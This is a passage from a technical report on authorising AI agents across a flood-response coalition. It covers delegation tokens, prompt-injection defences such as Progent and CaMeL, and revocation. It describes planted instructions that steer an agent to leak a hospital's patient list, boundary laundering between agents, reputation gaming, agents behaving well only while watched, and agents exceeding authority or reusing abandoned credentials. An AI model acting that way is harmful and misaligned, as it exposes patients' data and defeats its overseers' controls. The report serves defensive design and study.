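A Macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and some text into a short code. Suppose the county has a secret key k and issues a token for reading planning data. Two limits then narrow it:

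s₀ = HMAC(k, token identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "shelter counts only")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "before 18:00 today")

The next holder gets the identifier, the two limits and s₂. It can add a third limit by using s₂ as the next key, but it cannot remove the time limit because that would require s₁, which nobody can calculate from s₂. The county knows k, so it can repeat the calculation and check the result.

The hospital could check this token only if the county shared k or answered a query. Biscuits use public-key signatures, so any member with the county's public key can check them, which suits a coalition better. With either format, the verifier must also understand each limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) found good building blocks for narrowing authority but no shared vocabulary that would let a receiver verify what the limits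 mean.

Someone also has to choose the limits. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that select a token's permissions by comparing each permission's meaning with the task. One of these, CAPMAS, combines this with Macaroons. If the selection is too broad, the token's limits will be enforced correctly but will still give the agent more access than the task needs.

### Who may vouch for what

A verifiable credential is a signed set of claims that its holder can show to different organisations. The credential in *Binding Agent ID* (2025) contains the identities of the agent and its user, a task definition, the authorised scope, a security level and a validity period. The agent's software drafts the credential, and the user signs it after a biometric check. A charity using this method would have to make sure its coordinator reads the draft before signing it, because otherwise the agent would in effect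 set its own permissions.

The format does not determine who may make which claim. In the flood network, the charity can confirm that it hired the contractor, but it should not be the only source for its own accreditation. The contractor knows best which model the agent runs but has a reason to hide an unapproved change. An independent evaluator could confirm test results, and only the county can decide whether "supply planner" is the right role in its systems. Each member could keep a list of the issuers it accepts for each attribute. The hospital might require an independent test before releasing transfer counts, while the county might accept the contractor's word before sharing data on road closures.

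Strangers can use trust negotiation to decide what to reveal. Each side shows its credentials in stages and releases sensitive ones only after it has seen enough from the other. For instance, the charity might show its contract with the contractor only to a public authority. The county could first send its government certificate, which it shows to anyone, and the charity would reply with its accreditation and the contract. But if each side waited for the other to release its sensitive document first, the negotiation would stop until a person intervened.

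Letting agents register themselves is faster but gives little reason to trust them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect language models to tools and data, has used a method that lets any client register and receive credentials. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable organisation. A listing in a public directory is not a reason to trust a service either.

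### From the trust anchor to the first token

Suppose the charity has never worked with the county, but a national relief registry accredits it. The county can admit the logistics agent quickly if the following agreements already exist:

| Agreed beforehand | Who agrees | Why the admission needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The registry's public key is a trust anchor | County and registry | To recognise an unfamiliar charity |
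| The charity's key and accreditation are on record | Charity and registry | To check delegations from the charity |
| The contractor's platform may identify agents | Charity and contractor | To connect the agent to its operator |
| "Supply planner" has a published meaning and a maximum set of permissions | County and registry | To translate the charity's request into county permissions |
| Tokens follow a common format | All four | To let their software process the credentials |
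| The contractor has a responsible contact and accepts liability terms | Charity and contractor, on terms the county accepts | To have someone answer for the agent |

The admission then takes seven steps:

1. The contractor's platform identifies the running agent and gives it a short-lived credential tied to a new private key.
2. A charity coordinator signs in to the charity's server and approves the delivery task, its permissions and the 72-hour limit.
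3. The agent presents its credential to the charity's server. The server returns a statement that names the coordinator, the charity and the agent, and is valid only at the county's token service.
4. The agent sends this statement to the county and proves that it holds the matching private key.
5. The county's token service checks the charity's signature, then follows the registry's signature to the trust anchor. It also checks the intended recipient and the expiry date.
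6. A county officer confirms that the network needs the agent. The token service assigns the role of supply planner and removes any permission above the agreed maximum.
7. The agent receives its first county token and uses it to request the shelter counts. The policy enforcement point checks the token, and the decision point applies the county's rules.

The county now has good evidence about the program, its operator and the charity's delegation, but no direct evidence about how the agent will behave. The token works only at the county, so the hospital has to either run its own exchange or accept the county's decision.

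The county should also limit the number of instances of the agent and require a separate key for each one, because it cannot tell apart instances that share a key.

If the charity is not in the registry, a county officer can telephone it, compare a short fingerprint of its key and register it by hand. These steps are technically simple, but the officer also has to judge during the flood whether the charity is genuine. Nobody appears to have published a timed test of either version of this process with an AI agent in a multi-organisation emergency.

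### Where the standards stand

Several of the parts are already official standards. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed documents current on 16 August 2026, list OAuth 2.0, token exchange and a method for writing detailed permission requests as published IETF standards. Verifiable credentials are also a published standard, from the World Wide Web Consortium. WIMSE and the newer OAuth 2.1 were still drafts, as was AIMS, which addresses agent authentication and authorisation together but had no working group behind it. MCP had stronger authorisation rules by then, but these cover only the connection between a client and a server, not a chain of delegations.

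The review also rates three configurations against seven requirements, such as attributing each action to a person and preventing the use of expired authority. An agent workflow between two organisations with no shared identity provider, policy vocabulary or logs scored "none" on all seven. Surapani and colleagues constructed this case because they found no documented implementation in the literature they reviewed. The flood network would do better if its organisations made the agreements in the table in advance.

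NIST's planned project will not initially cover external agents from untrusted sources, because organisations can better control and observe their own agents. In the February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked for comments by 2 April on questions including what information an agent's identity needs, whether that identity should be permanent or last for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware.

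NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later post by two of the paper's authors, warns that people are already sharing their passwords and long-lived keys with agents. Shared credentials make it unclear who acted, and anyone who steals a long-lived key can keep using it. The post recommends giving each agent its own identity, bound to the person or system that operates it, and short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that work only at their intended recipient. It also recommends requiring the sender to prove that it holds a private key, so that a copied token is useless on its own. The flood network could adopt all this advice, but the post does not explain how a coalition should accept another organisation's agent.

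The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a NIST session on 10 November 2026. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) still refers to the demonstration project as a planned one.

### Four unsolved problems of federation

The older federation systems assume a stable human user, a single sign-in and a trust relationship arranged beforehand. Surapani and colleagues name four research problems that arise when agents act across organisations instead:

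- **Issuer trust:** Who may make claims about an agent's role or abilities, and how should a server judge a claim from an unfamiliar organisation? A relief registry helps only if the county has a reason to trust its accreditation process.
- **Scope negotiation:** How can organisations agree on what a task permits in their different systems? "Plan deliveries" might include reading patient numbers at the county but not at the hospital.
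- **Liability:** Whose evidence counts when a chain of agents causes harm, and what must each party keep? If insulin goes to the wrong shelter, the county, charity and contractor may have records that disagree.
- **Private disclosure:** How much of the delegation chain does each verifier need to see? The utility may need proof that a coordinator approved the task, but not the coordinator's name.

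Cryptography can help most with private disclosure. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, can show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, but they become harder to build when several organisations have issued and narrowed an agent's authority. Liability and trust in issuers depend mainly on contracts, law and institutions, so a better token format would not settle them.

### Trust earned by behaviour

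A network could instead give an unknown agent little access at first and extend it as the agent behaves well. *Decentralized Trust-Based Access Control for Dynamic Collaborative Environments*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, develops this idea for groups that form quickly and cannot predict or refuse new members. Each resource owner judges a member's reputation and risk from past behaviour. The group needs no central list of roles or permissions, and owners keep control of what they contribute.

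The design fits the flood network's decentralised structure, but it comes from access control for collaborative groups and does not show that a record of an AI agent's behaviour predicts what the agent will do. The flood network can also refuse entry to an agent, so it does not have to rely on reputation alone.

The time available is a serious limitation. Suppose an agent has made n requests without misuse. If the requests are independent and equally risky, the highest misuse rate p that the record does not rule out at the 95% level satisfies

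(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 requests without misuse, a misuse rate of about 1% is still plausible. At that rate, the next 1,000 requests would include about ten cases of misuse. Real requests also vary, so 300 correct readings of shelter counts are weak evidence of how the agent would handle patient data.

Some evidence suggests that agents repeat their mistakes. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran agents four times on the same multi-step tasks and recorded when they exceeded their authorisation. On tasks where this happened at least once, it happened in about 83% to 86% of runs on average. An agent's record may therefore predict its behaviour well when the task is the same. But tasks keep changing during a flood, and an agent could commit the same violation almost every time it performs a new one.

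An operator could manipulate a reputation system by building a good record with harmless requests and then asking for sensitive data, or by discarding a bad record and returning with a new key. Ten copies of an agent could share a reputation that only one of them earned. An agent might also behave well only while it expects to be watched. Surapani and colleagues note that safety researchers already study this possibility.

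Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a fixed ceiling on what good behaviour can earn. The original grant sets a maximum set of effects B and a smaller set that is active at first. If the agent or its operator proposes a new set at time t, the permissions that become active are

Pₜ = proposed permissions at time t ∩ B.

Suppose the agent's maximum permissions, B, let it read shelter counts and road closures, propose deliveries, and issue dispatch orders that an officer has approved. The county initially withholds the permission to issue orders. After a day, an officer reviews a sample of the agent's proposals and activates that permission. The agent cannot gain access to patient names, however well it performs, because B does not include them.

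Zhang and Zhang prove that no protected effect can fall outside every ceiling that users have set, provided that four conditions hold:

- The monitor checks every protected action.
- The effects it approves include everything the action will actually do.
- All active and delegated authority stays within a ceiling.
- The agent cannot change the monitor.

If an agent games the evidence that unlocks permissions, the ceiling, B, prevents only harm that would require permissions beyond it. When the agent can produce that evidence itself, Zhang and Zhang treat B as the real security limit, so the county should choose B as if the agent could use all of it from the start. A lower limit is secure only if it depends on evidence the agent cannot produce itself, such as an independent evaluation or a new human signature.

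The agent could still do serious harm within the ceiling. It could send all the water to the wrong school, or put one member's data into a delivery proposal that another member can read. The proof does not cover information flowing between permitted actions in this way. Choosing B also requires the county to predict the work, which is as hard here as for fixed roles.

As with emergency overrides, an agent's record of past behaviour is a reasonable basis for allowing reversible actions, but not for releasing patient names or detailed substation maps.

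### Agents that change after approval

An agent can keep the same name and key but become quite different from the agent the county approved. The identity organisation Kantara calls one version of this "identity drift", where an agent's capabilities change but its trust and authorisation levels stay the same, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Zhang and Zhang propose adding a list of permitted changes, called a transition envelope, to each grant. Any change outside the list would suspend the grant, even if the agent's next request is within its ceiling.

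They distinguish six classes of change. In the flood network, these could look as follows:

| What changes | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Control of behaviour | The contractor switches to another language model | Evaluate the agent again |
| Capability | The agent gains a tool for messaging drivers | Recalculate its permissions |
| Delegation | It starts a second agent to plan routes | Give the new agent only the permissions for that task |
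| Task phase | It moves from proposing deliveries to issuing orders | Require approval for the new phase |
| Trust context | It stores a comment from a shelter record as a lasting rule | Track the source and review the rule before important actions |
| Enforcement | Someone disables the officer's approval step | Stop the agent until an outside authority restores the control |

The change of task phase is easy to miss because the agent's model, tools and code can all stay the same, but the county can detect it from the agent's requests. A model change on the contractor's side is harder to see, so the county depends on attestation or a report from the contractor.

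Surapani and colleagues suggest binding a credential to a digital fingerprint of the agent's instructions, model identifier, tools and memory, so that any change would invalidate the credential. But Zhang and Zhang point out that exact matching rejects many harmless changes. For example, the logistics agent might update its memory after every shelter report and need a new credential each time.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes reconsidering an agent's access only when a change affects something the authorisation depends on. A new list of shelter names in the agent's memory would probably not prompt a review, but a stored instruction to ignore delivery limits would. This is more practical than exact matching, but someone has to identify correctly in advance what the authorisation depends on.

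When an agent's model changes, *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes comparing the old and new versions on the same tasks. Repeated runs of the old version show how much its behaviour normally varies. The new version passes only if its difference from the old one is within that normal variation on every measured dimension. The test checks whether behaviour has been preserved, so a new model that repeats the old one's mistakes could pass.

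Zhang and Zhang present their scheme as a formal model and have not measured how often harmless changes would suspend a grant. In a 72-hour deployment, the county could forbid model changes. If the contractor then needed to replace the model to fix a security flaw, the county would suspend the agent, have the new version evaluated and readmit the agent with a new credential.

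## Limiting what an admitted agent reads and does

Once the county has admitted the logistics agent, the agent holds valid tokens for a set of operations, such as reading road closures or messaging a shelter. The members agreed that it would use these operations only to deliver supplies, so an action can be unauthorised even when the agent holds a valid token for it.

One difficulty is that the agent picks its own route to the goal, so Zhou and Zhang would have it compare plans by the access they need. A plan that sends records to an outside service may need every permission it asks for, but the task doesn't need them if processing the records locally works equally well. If G is the set of permissions in the grant and A(π) is the set that plan π requires, the agent should look for an adequate plan with

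A(π) ⊆ G

and ask for more only if it finds none. For example, the logistics agent could ask a shelter's manager how many generators the shelter needs before it asks the utility for a substation map.

The agent can also infer sensitive information by combining data that is harmless separately. Suppose it is allowed to read the hourly number of patients arriving at each shelter and the county's dispatch orders. At two in the morning, the school shelter's count rises by one. One order has just sent an ambulance from Mill Lane to the school, and another now sends dialysis supplies there. Without seeing a patient list, the agent can infer that someone from Mill Lane has kidney failure.

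Finally, the text an agent reads can steer what it does.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do something they don't have permission to do. The system that receives the request checks only the program's permissions. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a case of this, in which the agent acts on text from a data source with the authority of the person it works for.

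Suppose a hospital officer has approved an override that lets the logistics agent read the transfer list for one ambulance convoy, so that it can find oxygen for the patients. A partner then uploads a road report. One line in it tells the reader to send the current patient transfer list to an outside "roads desk" before routing any ambulance. The partner may know nothing about this line, because an attacker could have typed it into a public form that the partner used to compile the report. The attack then takes three steps:

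1. The agent reads the road report, as its role allows.
2. It reads the transfer list, as the override allows.
3. It sends a message, as its role allows.

An agent can pass every access check and still send a hospital's list to someone the hospital would never have shown it to. Attribute rules would prevent this only if they also covered the recipient or the content of the message.

The agent needs permission to read the collection of road reports, and the text in those reports can influence the agent. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the system to consult two records at each tool call, one showing who delegated authority to whom and the other showing where the content behind the action came from.

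Zhou and Zhang's principle is that what an agent reads must not add to its authority. A staff directory can therefore supply the address of a school manager the agent may already write to, but a road report cannot add a new recipient. Restricting the form of an answer is not enough to enforce this principle. If an agent asks whether a list is cleared for release and accepts only "yes" or "no", a "yes" from the wrong source would still release the list.

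Some newer models resist planted instructions well. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without an added defence, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against treating this as general immunity, because in other tests, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested. A response network therefore also needs controls outside the model.

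### Checking each tool call

Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a policy. Each rule in the policy allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, which are the details the agent fills in. For the oxygen task, a simplified policy might contain three rules:

- `allow read_road_report when {district in flooded_districts}`
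- `allow read_transfer_list when {convoy == 7}`
- `allow send_message when {recipient in [county_dispatch, school_shelter]}`

When the agent calls a tool, Progent goes through four steps:

1. It selects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the "forbid" rules and blocks the call if one applies.
3. It tests the "allow" rules and lets the call through if one applies.
4. It blocks the call if no rule applies.

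The planted instruction leads the agent to call `send_message` with the roads desk as the recipient. No rule allows this, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error giving the reason. The agent can then continue looking for oxygen. The check doesn't use a language model, so persuasive text can't influence the result.

Writing a policy by hand for every delivery would take too long. Progent has a language model draft the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside data. The model then proposes changes as the work proceeds, and by that time it may have read the road report. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that P allows, an update that satisfies

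A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

adds no permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other update is an expansion and requires approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be true together, makes the comparison. The road report might fool the model into proposing the roads desk as a permitted recipient, but the solver would still identify this as an expansion.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because planted text could loosen the policy through these updates. The solver check turns any such loosening into a request for approval, so the remaining danger is that the approver grants it. The paper also notes that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and a solver cannot check whether the original policy was sensible.

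Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with instructions planted in the data, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both. A simulated user approved every policy expansion in these tests, so the low rates did not depend on careful approval. Without policy updates, the initial policy reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

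Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The same confusion could arise by accident in a response network, for example if the county and the charity both offered a tool called "send order".

Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only calls the task needs. An instruction in the road report could make the agent copy patients' names into a message to the school shelter, which is an approved recipient. Progent can inspect the message, but it does not trace the names back to the hospital's list.

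### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control follows data after the agent has read them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two labels for each piece of data. An integrity label records whether the source is trusted, and a confidentiality label can list who may read the data. If the agent combines x and y, the result is untrusted if either input was untrusted, and its permitted readers are

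readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose only the hospital and the county may read the transfer list, while all four members may read the shelter counts. Then only the hospital and the county may read a delivery plan based on both the list and the counts. If charity volunteers staff the school's message desk, the agent cannot send the plan there.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, can block consequential actions, such as emailing an outside address, while the agent's context contains untrusted data. On its own, this rule would prevent the logistics agent from issuing an order after it had opened a road report. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables outside the planning model's context. A separate model without tools can extract an answer from these variables in a fixed format, such as a list of streets.

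CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from outside data more strictly. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" language model sees the user's request but no outside data. It writes a plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, a "quarantined" model without tools extracts it.
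4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

For the oxygen task, the program might look like this:

- `closures = extract(read_road_report(), "closed streets")`
- `oxygen = extract(read_transfer_list(7), "number needing oxygen")`
- `send_message(school_shelter, [oxygen, closures])`

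The planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model, and the program has no step that sends anything to a roads desk. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return false closures, which might send a truck the wrong way. The last line also needs the hospital to write a rule that releases such totals to the shelter, because the oxygen figure comes from the transfer list and is restricted to the same readers.

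CaMeL's fixed program protects the choice of actions. Its tags and policies protect the data those actions use, so without policies that data is unprotected.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, in the original tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack in the same benchmark when suitable policies were enforced. With those policies, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

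### What later tests of CaMeL found

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports adapted runs of CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent completed 59, but at least 20 attacks succeeded against it. The developers of SecureClaw, a rival system, made the adaptations, so the task figures may understate what CaMeL can do with a better setup.

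*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports reruns of CaMeL. With policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when CaMeL used the model MiMo-v2.5. Two further attacks got past the separation of planning from data. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the agent wrote a program that turned whatever the file said into tool calls.

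Part of the difficulty is setting CaMeL up. Its planner writes a program before any tool has returned results, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance. Even then, most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan too early. This is a serious weakness for flood work. If a shelter reports halfway through a delivery that its refrigerator has failed, CaMeL can respond only if the program already has a branch for that case. The coordinator could start a new plan, but that decision would come from a person or from trusted rules.

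Replanning at every step uses more tokens, the units of text a model processes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tests versions of CaMeL and FIDES for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the undefended agent's token use. The FIDES version added 29.6 times, because it sent the full history back to the planner at every step.

A written plan does have the advantage that software can check it before anything happens. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, translates CaMeL's program into a diagram of possible steps and tests it against rules about their order. For the flood network, one rule could be

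always(issue order ⇒ officer has approved).

If any path through the program breaks the rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planner and requests a new plan. Its analysis of loops is conservative, so it may reject some safe plans.

### Harmless data that become sensitive together

Neither Progent nor CaMeL automatically prevents the inference about the Mill Lane patient. Progent would allow the agent to read both the patient counts and the dispatch orders, because each reading is permitted. In an information-flow system such as CaMeL, if every member may read both sources, every member may also read anything the agent derives from them. The formula for combined readers preserves existing restrictions but does not add a new one when the combination needs it.

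Other systems check the history of an agent's actions. Zhou and Zhang describe several that look for forbidden patterns in a record of events, and one that tracks what an agent has disclosed across tasks. The flood network could block an agent from reading a night's ambulance orders if it had already read a shelter's hourly patient counts for that night, but someone would have to foresee that combination. Surapani and colleagues count limits on aggregation among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

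In a coalition, each member may see only part of the agent's access history. The hospital knows that the agent read the patient counts, and the county knows that it read the dispatch orders. Two instances of the agent could also read one source each and share the results. Owners could protect the data more simply by releasing less detail. If the hospital published counts every six hours instead of every hour, single arrivals would be harder to identify, but the agent's deliveries would be less timely.

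### What each control assumes

Zhou and Zhang's survey compares what different controls depend on. The examples in the last column apply their analysis to the flood network.

| Control | What it assumes | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on each tool call, as in Progent | Rules describe the tool's real effects, and only an authorised source can expand the policy | A "save draft" tool also emails the draft to drivers |
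| Checks on the history of events | The monitor sees every relevant event and records it accurately | The agent reads hospital data through a connection that the monitor does not cover |
| Labels within one agent, as in CaMeL and FIDES | The system tracks how values influence one another, and its release rules are right | An untrusted report decides which value the program uses, but the value keeps a "trusted" label |
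| Labels passed between agents | Labels are accurate, and each agent preserves them | The charity's software discards the list of permitted readers |

Labels can fail within a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influence, and that their own extension has the same problem.

Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts" for tools, which describe what a tool may read, send and change. An enforcement point could compare the contract with the policy before each call. But a supplier can alter a tool's behaviour without changing its name or arguments, so someone has to keep the contract up to date.

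### When data and requests cross a border

A restriction can get lost when one organisation translates it for another. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The policy includes both limits, but the credential that carries it contains only "may send mail". The mail service would therefore deliver any message to anyone, even though it checks the credential correctly.

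They express the requirement as a formula. Let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it, and E(M(P)) everything those allow. If α translates these effects into the policy's terms, then

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧,

where ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy allows. The implementation may block some permitted actions but must not allow any others.

In the flood network, the hospital might label its transfer counts "hospital and county only". If the charity's software recognises only "public" and "internal", it might store the counts as "internal" and show them to every driver. To prevent this, the charity would have to add a matching label or refuse the data. The members could agree on a short list of labels before a flood, with a rule that software must not pass on data whose label it does not recognise.

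Instructions can also gain authority when they pass from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, a messaging service. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. The database also contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

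The database agent and the coordinator treated this text as data. But the coordinator included it in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The logistics agent could cause the same failure by pasting part of a road report into a request to another member's messaging agent.

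They also prove that this weakness is general. In any hierarchy of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data, some request lets that data change an agent's plan, provided the agents can handle a broad enough range of requests. This holds even when every agent is secure on its own.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving planner sees only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Data travel in the variables and keep their tags. They tested multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents.

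| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents used boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped these attacks, with a fairly small further drop in completed tasks. On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

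Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without data policies, so the zeros in the table do not show that multi-CaMeL would keep patient data from the wrong readers. Their agents also formed a hierarchy in which each had one superior, but agents in a response network may communicate as equals. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave that case for future work.

### Who can install the controls

The county can put a tool-call check in front of its own systems without changing the contractor's agent. CaMeL has to run inside the agent, so the contractor would have to install it, and the other members would have to rely on the contractor's word or on attestation that it is running. Tool-call checks in front of each owner's systems are therefore the more realistic starting point for a network that has to admit an agent within hours. The network can add labels later where members have prepared for them.

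The members should not simply merge their policies into one Progent installation, because a county rule placed first could override the hospital's refusal. Progent applies permanent policies in order of priority, so it shares this weakness with any scheme in which the first applicable rule decides. Each owner can avoid the problem by checking calls to its own resources separately.

These checks work only if every route to a resource goes through an enforcement point. Progent has a version that users can add as a proxy to relay the agent's connections, but it does not cover tools built into the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe lower-level controls that restrict a program's network requests or file access. These can catch activity that a tool-call check misses, but they must then match each request to an action in the policy.

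NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find an abandoned credential and use it to gain more access. METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident is evidence that written limits do not restrict an agent that can reach other working credentials. Before admitting an agent, each member should therefore remove old credentials from any files or logs the agent will be able to read.

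### Asking a person to approve

Some actions should still wait for a person's approval, such as releasing patients' names or expanding a policy. Automatic checks can keep the number of approval requests manageable. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions. At that rate, if the logistics agent's policy changed 500 times in a ten-hour shift, there would be 30 requests, or three an hour. A flood would probably produce more, because it involves more surprises than the benchmark.

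No attacks succeeded in these tests when people reviewed the first policy and every expansion. But Shi and colleagues assumed that reviewers had strong security awareness, and would reject a malicious recipient and never grant unlimited use of highly sensitive tools. A tired officer on a night shift may be less careful.

People may also approve requests by habit, which is one possible explanation for the 93% approval rate that a vendor reported for its coding agent. NIST compares this risk to a problem in login security, where attackers send repeated prompts until someone accepts one, and argues that an agent that asks too often could likewise train its users to click "allow". Costa and colleagues also warn of confirmation fatigue. The risk is credible, but this evidence does not show how often people approve a harmful request because they have stopped reading.

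Approving requests out of habit also weakens accountability. The record would show that a hospital officer agreed to release the list, even though the officer never considered the request.

One remedy is for agents to request approval less often. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations into a single request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. They also describe Prudentia, a system from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that considers policies and data labels during planning so that the agent makes fewer unnecessary requests. NIST mentions approved "flight plans", which let a person review a set of actions in advance. This would suit a routine delivery round, but a plan approved in the evening may no longer be appropriate if a bridge closes overnight.

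The request should also include any less intrusive option. It might read, "Send the names of 12 patients to the school shelter? The number needing oxygen may be enough." The enforcement point should fill in the recipient and the records from the actual tool call, because if the agent wrote the whole request, a planted instruction could make it describe the roads desk as a routine county contact.

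NIST also warns that an agent can use a request for human input to ask for passwords or other sensitive information. An officer who supplied a password would give the agent access to their whole account instead of one permission. The approval screen should therefore have no field for credentials.

If nobody at the hospital answers an agent's request for patients' names, the request should expire, and the agent should continue with the work that doesn't require the names.

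## Revoking an agent's access

The county office admitted the logistics agent for 72 hours but may need to end its access sooner. Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger revocation, including the end of the task, a change to the agent's model or instructions, a leaked credential, an unusual pattern of calls and a detected prompt injection. Revoking the agent's access can be harder than closing a departing employee's account at a single organisation, because the agent may hold credentials from several members, share its work with other agents and have orders waiting in queues that the county does not run.

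### Five meanings of "revocation"

People use the word for five actions that have different results:

| Action | Example in the flood network | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a credential | The county cancels a token that leaked into a log | The agent's right to request a new token |
| Withdrawing one grant | The hospital stops sharing its transfer counts | The agent's access to the county's data |
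| Removing an agent | The county ends the logistics agent's admission | Other agents that received work from it |
| Removing an organisation | The charity leaves the network | Agents that other members admitted in their own name |
| Stopping work under way | The charity holds back a dispatch order | The agent's permission to issue another order |

If an agent's token leaks, the agent can continue its work with a new one. But if a planted instruction is stored in the agent's memory, the county has to remove the agent, because a new token would only restore the compromised agent's access.

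Surapani and colleagues distinguish four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. An officer who sees strange requests overnight could suspend the agent and leave the final decision to the day shift. Retiring an agent ends its access without deleting its record, so others can still check what it did.

Each member can withdraw only what it granted. The hospital can stop the agent from reading transfer counts, but only the county can end the agent's admission to the network. If the county does so, the hospital's server has to receive that update.

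### How other members find out

The county could publish a revocation list, a signed list of the credentials it has cancelled. The hospital would download the list at intervals and refuse any credential on it. If the county publishes a new list every hour, though, a credential cancelled just after publication can keep working for almost an hour.

With an online status check, the hospital asks the county whether a credential is still valid each time the agent presents it. The answer is current, but every request has to wait for it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that the delay also grows with the number of delegations behind a token.

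The county could instead push a signal to every member as soon as it cancels a credential. South points to the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation protocol for such messages. dRBAC monitored delegations in a similar way. South still considers revocation largely unsolved where agents have passed on tokens without contacting a server, because nothing carries the signal down the chain of agents.

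An agent with a short-lived token has to renew it every few minutes. The county can end the agent's access by refusing the next renewal, so it doesn't need to send a revocation signal.

A pushed signal can also arrive without taking effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a test system with eight gateways, the enforcement points between agents and their tools. Two receivers each passed revocation signals on to four of the gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the signal, so the sender recorded a successful delivery. In every trial, its four gateways let through 112 of the 225 calls that followed the revocation, and all 112 changed a file or a database.

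The proportion is close to half because the blocked receiver served half the gateways. The test therefore shows what such a fault can do, but not how often it happens. Liu and colleagues also ran a live agent on ten tasks, twice under each condition. When every gateway enforced the revocation, all 31 of the agent's later calls failed. With the fault, 344 later calls got through and made 145 changes.

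A second delivery route might not have fixed the fault, because the sender had already marked the signal as delivered. The county should therefore consider a revocation complete only when every enforcement point has confirmed that it now refuses the agent. Liu and colleagues also require independent evidence that no later action took effect.

### Choosing a token lifetime

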